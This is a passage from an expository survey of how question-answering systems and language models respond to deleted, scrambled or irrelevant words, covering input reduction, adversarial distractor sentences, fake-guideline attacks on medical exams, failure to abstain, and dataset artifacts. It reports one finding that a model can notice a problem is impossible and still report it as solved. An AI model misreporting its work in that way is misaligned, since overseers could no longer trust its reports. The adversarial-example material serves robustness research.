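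A word's importance score can change abruptly when another word is deleted. In the review with two words of praise, deleting "superb" lowered confidence by only 0.01 but raised the score of "delightful" from 0.01 to 0.44. So the words left at the end of a reduction matter for the last fragment, but they may have mattered very little in the full question. This is how leave-one-out can highlight sensible words in the original question while input reduction ends with "did".

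### Training the models to be unsure

If overconfidence is to blame, training a model to be unsure about fragments ought to help. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is highest when all the answers are equally likely. With three labels, probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 give an entropy of 0.52, and an even split gives 1.10. They ran input reduction on the training examples, collected the shortest fragments $\tilde{x}$, and trained the existing models further to maximise

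$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary examples, and the second rewards uncertainty about fragments. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

| Dataset | Words left, before training | Words left, after training | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
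| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

After this training, accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, and their accuracy on VQA rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. Their gains on SNLI were small, and their accuracy on neutral items fell from 52.66% to 50.50%. Training on randomly cut examples of the same lengths didn't make the reduced inputs longer, so the effect depended on which words were removed.

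Part of this improvement may be an artifact of input reduction. When a model's probabilities on fragments are nearly even, a small change can alter its top answer, so input reduction will stop sooner even if the model treats ordinary questions as before. Longer fragments also give people more information. The preference test is more persuasive because it compares fragments of equal length. The share of workers who preferred the reduced SQuAD questions to randomly cut ones rose from 53.70% to 62.75%.

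Another result suggests that overconfidence is not the full explanation. Feng and colleagues took 50 of BiMPM's reduced hypotheses for each label and gave them to a different network for the same task, the Decomposable Attention Model. It chose the same label 81.3% of the time, whereas unrelated guesses would agree about a third of the time. Overconfidence alone would not explain this agreement. Both networks were trained on SNLI, and they probably learned the same links between particular words and labels there. Feng and colleagues tested this transfer only on SNLI, so the result doesn't show whether another reading system would answer "did" as DrQA does.

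### What a surviving word shows

The experiment shows that the word "did" is enough for DrQA to answer the Tesla question when it also has the passage. It doesn't show that DrQA relied on "did" to answer the full question, and the word may not contribute to the answer at all. If DrQA would pick the same span for an empty question, the passage alone determines the answer, and any leftover word would have given the same result.

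The search also favours striking results. A seven-word question has 126 shorter versions with at least one word, and input reduction looks for a very short one that preserves the answer. Counting how often a model keeps its answer after random deletions would show how it treats a typical fragment. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Feng and colleagues searched for fragments that preserved the model's answer and then showed those fragments to people. A search that deleted words for as long as one particular person kept the same answer might also end with a fragment that looks odd to everybody else.

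Neither DrQA nor the other two systems could decline to answer, so keeping the old answer is not in itself a mistake. The high confidence is more troubling, because confidence was the only signal they could give that something was wrong. But even the high confidence is open to the general objection that a question consisting of "did" is unlike anything in the training data.

A second study of DrQA from the same year reached a similar result with a different method. In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) used LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, and uses the weights as importance scores. The researchers scored the words of each question once, deleted them starting with the lowest score, and kept the shortest version that DrQA still answered correctly. "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?"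 was reduced to "type", and DrQA still answered "sedimentary".

In the most extreme cases, the researchers could remove over 90% of a question's words and DrQA would still answer correctly. They used 800 questions that DrQA had answered correctly in full, and they counted an answer as correct if it shared at least one word with the recorded answer. Of the shortest versions that still worked, 32% were one word long and a tenth needed seven words or more. Half contained a question word such as "who" or "what", which at least narrows down the kind of answer.

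A question-answering system that copes without grammar may still use it when it is there, so Basaj and colleagues go too far in concluding that these systems disregard grammar. They observe, more convincingly, that SQuAD passages are short and keep to one topic. A passage about the Grand Canyon will probably mention only one "type" of anything, so a single keyword is enough to find it. On that view, the systems can cope without grammar partly because most words in the test questions were never needed to locate the answer.

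### Deleting words from prompts for large language models

The most similar tests on large language models suggest that few of these models could answer questions from only one or two words. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, deleted words by part of speech from the questions in five datasets and gave the shortened questions to eight models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. The GPT-5 column shows results for the model they call GPT-5.4 but list as a version of GPT-5 from August 2025.

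| Words kept | GPT-4o, GSM8K | GPT-5, GSM8K | GPT-4o, BoolQ | Claude Sonnet 4.6, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.8 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| All except articles, prepositions and similar words | 74.4 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 22.1 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Nouns and numbers | 5.8 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50%, so wrong guesses alone can't explain a score of 5.7%. Most of the replies must have contained no "yes" or "no" that the scoring program could find, and it counted those replies as errors. The maximum reply length also shrank at each level. Some of the fall in score therefore reflects replies with no answer, which may be the right response to a bare list of nouns.

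The comparison with DrQA is also unequal. Adeyemi and colleagues applied a fixed filter to the whole message, whereas input reduction searches for deletions that preserve the answer and leaves the passage intact. Some deletions also make a problem impossible for anyone to solve. In one arithmetic problem, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest. When Adeyemi and colleagues shortened it with a separate compression program, the program deleted the word "four", which is needed to work out the answer.

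Removing fewer words, or choosing them better, does less harm. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) removed the 20% of the prompt with the lowest importance scores, and most models did as well as before on four tasks. It is hard to predict which words matter. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that deleting "the" from question-answering prompts made almost no difference, but deleting "a" lowered performance.

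*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) is closer to input reduction, because it looks for text that can be removed without changing the output. On average, 65.3% could be removed, and up to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. However, the removed text came from worked examples in the prompt, and it isn't surprising that a large model can do a familiar task with fewer of them. The whole test also used just 1,749 characters of text.

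Deleting a single word can also have a seemingly disproportionate effect. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted one word at a time from the reasoning that four open models had written so far. In one case, removing "and" changed the next word from "complete" to "significant". When asked whether removing "and" would make a difference, the same model answered no. Depending on the model and dataset, the models answered no for between 10.7% and 79.7% of the words whose removal had changed the next word.

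Many of these changes may be trivial. "Complete" had a probability of 14.4% and "significant" had 12.1%, so a small shift was enough to swap them, and a different next word does not necessarily change the final answer. Still, Jiang and colleagues found that suppressing one influential prompt word that the model had judged irrelevant raised accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points. Some of these words therefore do affect answers, and deleting words is evidently a better way to find out which ones matter than asking the model.

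### Scrambled and unanswerable questions

Recent models resemble those of 2018 more closely in their tendency to answer questions that no longer make sense. In *CogMath*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered mathematics problems by shuffling the words within each clause or by removing a condition needed for the solution. They counted a failure whenever a model still gave the original answer. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 failed more often than two much weaker Llama models. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads models to "over-correct" a broken problem into a familiar one.

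A model that still gives the original answer to a shuffled problem may have put the words back in order, as a capable reader often can with a short clause. Liu and colleagues assume that people can't solve these versions. Their scoring also favors weak models, since any answer other than the original counts as a pass, even if it comes from confusion. When a condition is missing, reordering the words can't recover it, so a model that still gives the original answer must have remembered the problem or guessed what was missing.

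Unlike DrQA, a large language model can reply that it lacks the information to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, including some from SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions to SQuAD. For some arithmetic problems, they deleted everything before the final question. The egg problem would be reduced to how much "she" makes every day. Results ranged from near-perfect on a dataset of famous unknowns to almost no abstentions on a medical one, and larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. The tested models, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

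In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) ran a more controlled test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each of which gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and asks for new translations. They made two versions of each puzzle, one with a random example deleted and one without the example that the most questions seemed to need. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contains the word "hoti" ("is"), and two questions require it. They told the models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" when the examples were not enough.

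Across the 106 altered puzzles, the deletions led to no new abstentions from GPT-5.4, two from Gemini and 21 from Claude. Claude's were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so they didn't track how badly the puzzle was damaged. In a separate test, Gemini was given the answer key and judged whether each altered puzzle was still solvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original.

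This last result is weaker than it sounds, because each score covers a whole puzzle and the deletion leaves most of the puzzle's questions untouched. A model that got the damaged question wrong both times would also tie. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their test for a needed example is approximate, because parts of a deleted word can appear in other words. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Even so, the models almost never abstained, which would be surprising if they worked only from the examples and checked whether those were enough.

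Models trained to reason at length before answering are worse at declining to answer than the models they were trained from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such pairs and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average, even on mathematics. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy but made its abstention no better or worse. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gives examples in which ordinary models soon point out that a premise is missing, while reasoning models write at length and then answer anyway.

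The cause seems to differ from the one Feng and colleagues proposed for DrQA, whose confidence did not indicate a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the written reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training biases models toward answering. When they added instructions describing when to decline, both kinds of model abstained more often, with little increase in needless refusals.

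## Ignored content words and decisive filler words in question answering

Researchers can delete words from a question to see which ones a system doesn't need to answer it. They can also replace a word with one that has a different meaning, or add words irrelevant to the answer.

Systems make two kinds of mistake on such edits. Overstability is keeping the same answer when a change of wording should change it. Oversensitivity is changing the answer when a change of wording should make no difference. With $f$ for the system's answer and $h$ for a person's, an edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ exposes overstability if

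$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{although} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

and oversensitivity if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{although} \quad h(x') = h(x)$$

One system can make both mistakes if it relies on the wrong words. Suppose a system is given a picture of three dogs and two cats, and answers "3" whenever the question contains "many". It answers "How many dogs are there?" correctly, but it still answers "3" when "cats" replaces "dogs", which is overstability. It also answers "3" to "In not many words, what is the biggest animal here?", although it might have answered correctly without the opening phrase.

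### Spherical bricks and missing subjects

Mudrakarta and colleagues found that Kazemi and Elqursh's network for questions about pictures ignored content words and let filler words decide its answers. The network correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Integrated gradients gave high scores to only a few of the words, so the researchers changed some of the others. The network still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast the bricks were speaking.

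The network cannot indicate that bricks don't speak. The "spherical" question is better evidence because it has a sensible answer, and "very" is wrong.

To measure this on many questions, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently got low scores. They used ten such nouns, including "childhood", "copyrights" and "jumper". On average, 75.6% of the answers that had been correct stayed the same. But they had picked the nouns the network was least likely to respond to, and most of them turn the question into nonsense. Swapping "dog" for "cat" would have been a more natural test.

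The picture alone also accounts for some of the surviving answers. With an empty question, the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, answering correctly about 27% of the time instead of 61.1%. So at most about 44% of its correct answers could have survived without any question. That leaves at least 31% that depended on the question but not on its subject.

When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. In the same baseline as before, with no words at all, it kept 44.3% of it, so if the total was just over half, "color" added about six points. The word could only have helped on questions that contained it, because all the others had become empty.

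### Phrases that should change nothing

The highest-scoring words were mostly ones like "there", "what", "how" and "doing". Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three phrases using generic words with high scores and put them in front of the questions. For comparison, they tried three phrases made of low-scoring words.

| Words added before the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1 |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
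| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8 |
| "tell me" | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | 55.7 |

All six phrases lowered accuracy, so the network was oversensitive even to "tell me". Any unfamiliar opening seems to do some harm. But accuracy fell by 28.6 points with "in not many words" and by 11.3 with "answer this for me", although both are four words long. This supports the claim that the network relied heavily on particular generic words, though six handwritten phrases are a small sample.

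According to the paper's summary, such prefixes reduce accuracy to 19%. This figure combines the results for the three damaging phrases, counting a question as correct only if the network answers it correctly with every one of them. The same calculation for the three milder phrases gives 46.9%, so 19% should be compared with that figure rather than with 61.1%. With just one of the damaging phrases, the network still answers about a third of questions correctly.

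Newer systems that take both pictures and text also change their answers after harmless edits. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did so when the question was reworded or the picture was shifted by a few pixels. Its main result counts questions whose answer changed under at least one edit, so it grows with the number of edits tried, as the 19% does. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) added unnecessary descriptive detail to questions, which in most cases lowered the accuracy of the three models tested.

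These errors can be biased toward one answer. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), text unrelated to the picture usually made models answer "yes" less often. The effect was generally larger when the prompt said the text might be related to the picture. People might also give the text more weight if told this, so prompts without that suggestion are a better test of whether models and people rely on the same words.

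### Why "gold" led to the top row

Neural Programmer answered "which nation earned the most gold medals?" with an operation called "first", which picked the top row of a table that happened to be in rank order. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out why it selected this operation. For an empty question about the same table, it would have selected "max" at that step. The scores below show what changed its selection from "max" to "first".

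| Input | Score for choosing "first" |
|---|---|
| Match between question and column names | +1.96 |
| "gold" | +0.98 |
| "most" | −0.62 |
| "nation" | −0.42 |
| All other inputs together | −0.91 |

The scores add up to 0.99, almost the whole probability of "first". The word "most" correctly counted against "first", and elsewhere the system associates "most" with "max", but here "gold" outweighed "most". A person would read "most" as the instruction and "gold" as the name of the column to look in.

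Mudrakarta and colleagues call "gold" a trigger for "first", but the largest score belongs to a separate input that records which column names match the question. The table has a column called "gold", so the word probably also affected the choice through this input.

The program also included an operation that leaves out the last row. This is useful in medal tables that end with a row of totals, but in other medal tables it removes a country. The system tended to choose this operation for medal tables even when the question was empty. On average, 36.9% of the operations it selected were the same as those it selected for that table without a question.

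Filler words also affected the system's answers. For "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" led the system to select an operation called "next", and without "at" it gave a wrong answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted words like "at", "the" and "is" from the questions that the system had answered correctly, and its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, so about 85% of the correct answers did not need the filler words. The researchers did not retest the questions it had answered wrongly, so the 28.5% leaves out any answers that the deletions might have corrected.

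Adding filler did much more damage than removing it.

| Added phrase | Accuracy with phrase before question (%) | Accuracy with phrase after question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "in not many words" | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8 | 18.7 |
| "one way or another" | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| "do you know" | 31.2 | 29.5 |
| "please answer" | 32.3 | 30.7 |

Some of the harm plausibly arises because the system associates "not" with "next", "last" and "min", so "in not many words" probably makes it select one of these when the question calls for something else. As with the pictures, the most quoted figure, 3.3%, is a union, here over the first four phrases. The union over the two polite ones is 27.1%. A union over four phrases tends to be lower than a union over two, so even this comparison exaggerates the difference, but the results for single phrases are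 convincing on their own.

### Sentences that almost answer the question

The term "overstability" comes from an earlier study, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway" from the original passage, but answered "Jeff Dean" when the passage ended with "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

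They made these sentences in four steps. First, a program changed key words in the question, replacing adjectives and nouns with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign television. Next, the program picked a false answer of the right type, here "Central Park". It then combined the changed question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

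This produced up to five sentences for each question. Jia and Liang used whichever sentence led to the worst answer in the harder version of the test, and a random one in the easier version. They also gave both versions to people.

| | Original passage (F1) | Random added sentence (F1) | Worst added sentence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

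People's score on the worst sentences is misleadingly low, because different groups of workers answered each version and taking the worst of five results will pick up ordinary slips. The random sentences give a cleaner comparison. On those, the systems lost 28.8 points and people lost 3.4. People's wrong answers also came from the added sentence much less often, 27.3% of the time compared with 96.6% for the four systems studied most closely.

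By the definitions above, the "Jeff Dean" error looks like oversensitivity, because adding a sentence to the passage changed an answer that should have stayed the same. Jia and Liang call it overstability because they compare the added sentence with one that would answer the question. Changing "Super Bowl XXXIII" to "Champ Bowl XXXIV" should disqualify such a sentence, but the system still treated it as an answer.

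Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences of this kind, which raised its F1 on the harder version from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. Apparently it had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject names like "Jeff Dean", and had hardly improved at telling whether a sentence answers the question.

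### Predicting which sentences mislead

If a system relies on a few words of the question, an added sentence containing those words should mislead it more often than one without them. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this with 1,000 of Jia and Liang's sentences on a newer reading system that had answered all the original questions correctly. The sentences misled the system in 508 cases. They failed to mislead it 63% of the time when they lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

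The importance scores came from the original passage, so they predicted something about the system's behaviour on a new one, though not very accurately. The percentages imply that about 400 of the sentences lacked a high-scoring word. Predicting failure for those and success for the rest would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success.

It is also unclear whether the scores were needed. An added sentence that lacks an important noun tends to share fewer words with the question. Jia and Liang had already found that their attacks worked less well on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap. To tell whether the noun's score matters or only the overlap, one would have to compare sentences that lack a high-scoring noun with sentences that lack a low-scoring one, and Mudrakarta and colleagues report no such comparison.

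They did repair some failed attacks by putting a high-scoring noun back. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not mislead the system, but a sentence about its rank in Australia did. However, in three of the five cases they list, including this one, they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, which may have helped.

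### Parrots, novels and medical exams

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) later ran a very similar test on large language models in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. They added an irrelevant sentence to medical exam questions, using a medical term from a wrong answer option. In one question about a boy with a urinary infection, the added sentence was a joke comparing a novel's plot to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o chose the option with single-stranded DNA and called the joke a crucial hint in its written reasoning.

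Such sentences lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 17.9 points, depending on the model. The average loss was just under 4 points for proprietary models and almost 11 for general open-source ones. These losses are much smaller than in 2017.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. This counts against the explanation that they took the irrelevant sentences for hints, as a student might, because exam questions seldom contain pointless sentences. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that models lack doctors' ability to filter out irrelevant details. However, they did not give their questions to doctors, so their study lacks the human comparison that made Jia and Liang's result clear.

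In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made a harder version. They generated many candidate sentences for each question and kept the one that most strongly pushed a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, toward a wrong option. One of these sentences, about the patient's aunt having a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, switched a Llama model's answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". When the model wrote out its reasoning, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

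| Model | No added sentence (%) | Vishwanath and colleagues' sentences (%) | Hong and colleagues' sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Phi-4 | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |

The last column is close to a worst case because of how the sentences were selected. The middle column is a better guide to the effect of ordinary irrelevant remarks. All the models are also small by current standards.

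Hong and colleagues also tried added sentences that pointed to the correct option. Four models averaged 78.5% accuracy with these and 40.8% with the misleading ones. When the researchers blocked the models from using the added sentence, accuracy was about 65% in both cases. The models therefore relied on the irrelevant sentence whether it helped or hurt. Someone who looked only at accuracy would notice this reliance when it caused mistakes but would see it as an improvement when it produced correct answers.

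*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses false sentences rather than irrelevant ones, such as a sentence citing a made-up guideline that supports a wrong option. These sentences lowered average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with high reasoning effort, changed 65.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and GPT-5.4, with medium effort, changed 36.1%.

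This is weaker evidence that models differ from people, because a reader who trusts the guideline has a reason to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues had clinicians review the items but not answer them under test conditions. For the items they checked, the clinicians thought the original answer was still correct 84.3% of the time, so some of the models' changes may have been justified.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

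Newer models can seem unaffected by irrelevant text when one looks only at their average scores. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 21,000 characters of made-up words in front of questions, and asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. Suppose the text lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 50% on one question and raises it from 50% to 90% on another. The average doesn't change, although the model's behaviour on both questions does. To capture this, they measured instability as the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

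$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$, and $N$ is the number of questions. A model's answers vary a little even when the prompt stays the same, so they estimated that variation and subtracted it. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, for models that answered without reasoning first.

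| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

This is a very pure form of oversensitivity, because the added text has no meaning. Even about ten word pieces had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's new mistakes on these questions were mostly calculation errors. The text affected different questions in different models, so the cause is not simply that some questions are confusing. Changes tended to be larger on questions a model had already answered inconsistently, though the link was modest. On such questions, a small disturbance may be enough to change the answer.

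A little reasoning before answering removed much of GPT-5.4's instability, but some questions were still badly affected even at high reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues did not test people, but a person would probably skip 21,000 characters of gibberish, which is roughly what the model should do.

Irrelevant text that resembles the task is a harder test than gibberish. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 distractors to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.65% to 98.78%, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-32B fell by 26 points from 76.74%. When the researchers made the problems longer without those distractors, Qwen3-32B still scored 75.69%, so the drop came from the distractors' content rather than their length. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that irrelevant numbers in school problems reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, though it used only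 60 problems.

### Riddles without the trick

The clearest comparison of overstability in recent models and in people uses riddles. In a well-known one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that the horse is named Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles so that no trick was needed. In this one, they changed the last word to "Monday". They gave both versions of each riddle to nine models and 100 adults.

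| | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

People and models had trouble with opposite versions of the riddles, although their scores over both versions together were similar, at 65.8% for people and 67.9% for the models. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' mistakes came from treating a riddle as a trick question when it wasn't one.

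Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A model that recognises a famous riddle may give the famous answer and overlook the one word that makes it wrong.

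People mostly coped with the altered riddles, so the strange wording of some riddles doesn't explain the difference between people and models. One riddle is about what you call a fly with wings, and the expected answer is "a fly". Others include the question "How is this possible?" about something ordinary, which invites the reader to look for a trick. A more serious limitation is that the models answered with their reasoning modes off and gave only a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well anyway, which shows that a large language model can have learned a riddle and still respond to the changed word.

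Reasoning models from early 2025 still had this weakness. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), small changes to the conditions of school-level problems cut scores by more than half on average, and often by over 60% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. However, a model may take a changed condition for a typo and therefore answer the familiar problem instead.

Good altered problems are also hard to make. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) generated 450 variants of competition mathematics problems and kept only 34, after checking that each was consistent, could be solved and had a different answer from the original.

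Models from the second half of 2026 appear to do better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs each solvable problem with an altered twin that has no solution, so a model can't succeed by rejecting every problem. Among 21 of the 30 pairs, Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on 8 to 15, depending on the measure, and worse on at most one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had identical results on all 30. But according to the paper's full title, a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

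## Words that predict the label without justifying it

Training rewards a model for using any word that tends to appear with the right answer in the training examples, even if the word doesn't justify that answer. "Larkfield" is such a word in the restaurant reviews. An artifact is a pattern, left by the way people made a dataset, that predicts the label without justifying it. A model that learns to use an artifact instead of the intended evidence has learned a shortcut.

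### Giveaway words in SNLI

Many of the workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses seem to have had a habit for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are "at least three people" there, without mentioning their sex. The neutral hypothesis adds that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. In the contradiction, she is not taking money for them.

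To find the giveaway words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. They added 100 to every count so that very rare words would not top the list. The table gives some of the words they found in SNLI and in MultiNLI, a later dataset that workers produced in much the same way from ten genres of text.

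| Label | Words that go with it | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | replacing a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, favorite, because | adding a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | denying the caption, or naming something incompatible with it |

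"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably appears because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly without the premises, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%. A small neural network in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) scored 61.6% on SNLI, also using only the hypotheses. These results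 show that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but not whether a model given both sentences uses them.

No single word accounts for much of the 67%, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare. The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

Some of these clues are also less arbitrary than "Larkfield". A vague claim is more likely to be true than a specific one, so someone who had to guess without the caption would be right to guess that "There are animals outdoors" is true. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that "animal" does follow from "dog", and that removing every easy example would remove such inferences. It might also create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in entailed and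 neutral hypotheses, making it a clue against contradiction.

### A test for words that lean toward a label

How strongly may a word go with a label before it counts as an artifact? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest possible line. They argue that understanding language means combining words, so in a fair test of it no single word should shift the odds of any label. With two labels, this means

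$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every word $x_i$. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Ordinary film reviews do not meet it, because most reviews that contain "amazing" are favourable. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews should exploit this. But they regard it as a fact about how often people write "amazing" sincerely, and they would remove it from a test of whether a machine understands reviews.

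A real dataset will never split every word exactly evenly, so they use a standard statistical test to separate artifacts from luck. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences carry a given label, and the fair share is $p_0$, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples of a two-label dataset and 60% of them carry one label. The excess over the fair share of 0.50 is 0.10. The denominator, the typical size of a chance deviation, is $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.025$. So $z = 0.10/0.025 = 4$, and chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 30,000 tries.

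A $z$ of 4 would be ample evidence about one word, but Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words of SNLI's vocabulary. Among that many words, about one with no real link to the label would be expected to reach 4 by chance. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs with one label 60% of the time would need just over 600 occurrences to reach it.

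They also model how such a lean arises. Imagine that a worker thinks of examples in which "amazing" is equally often positive and negative, but rejects a fraction $r$ of the negative ones because they seem odd. For every positive example that survives, $1 - r$ negative ones do, so the positive share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

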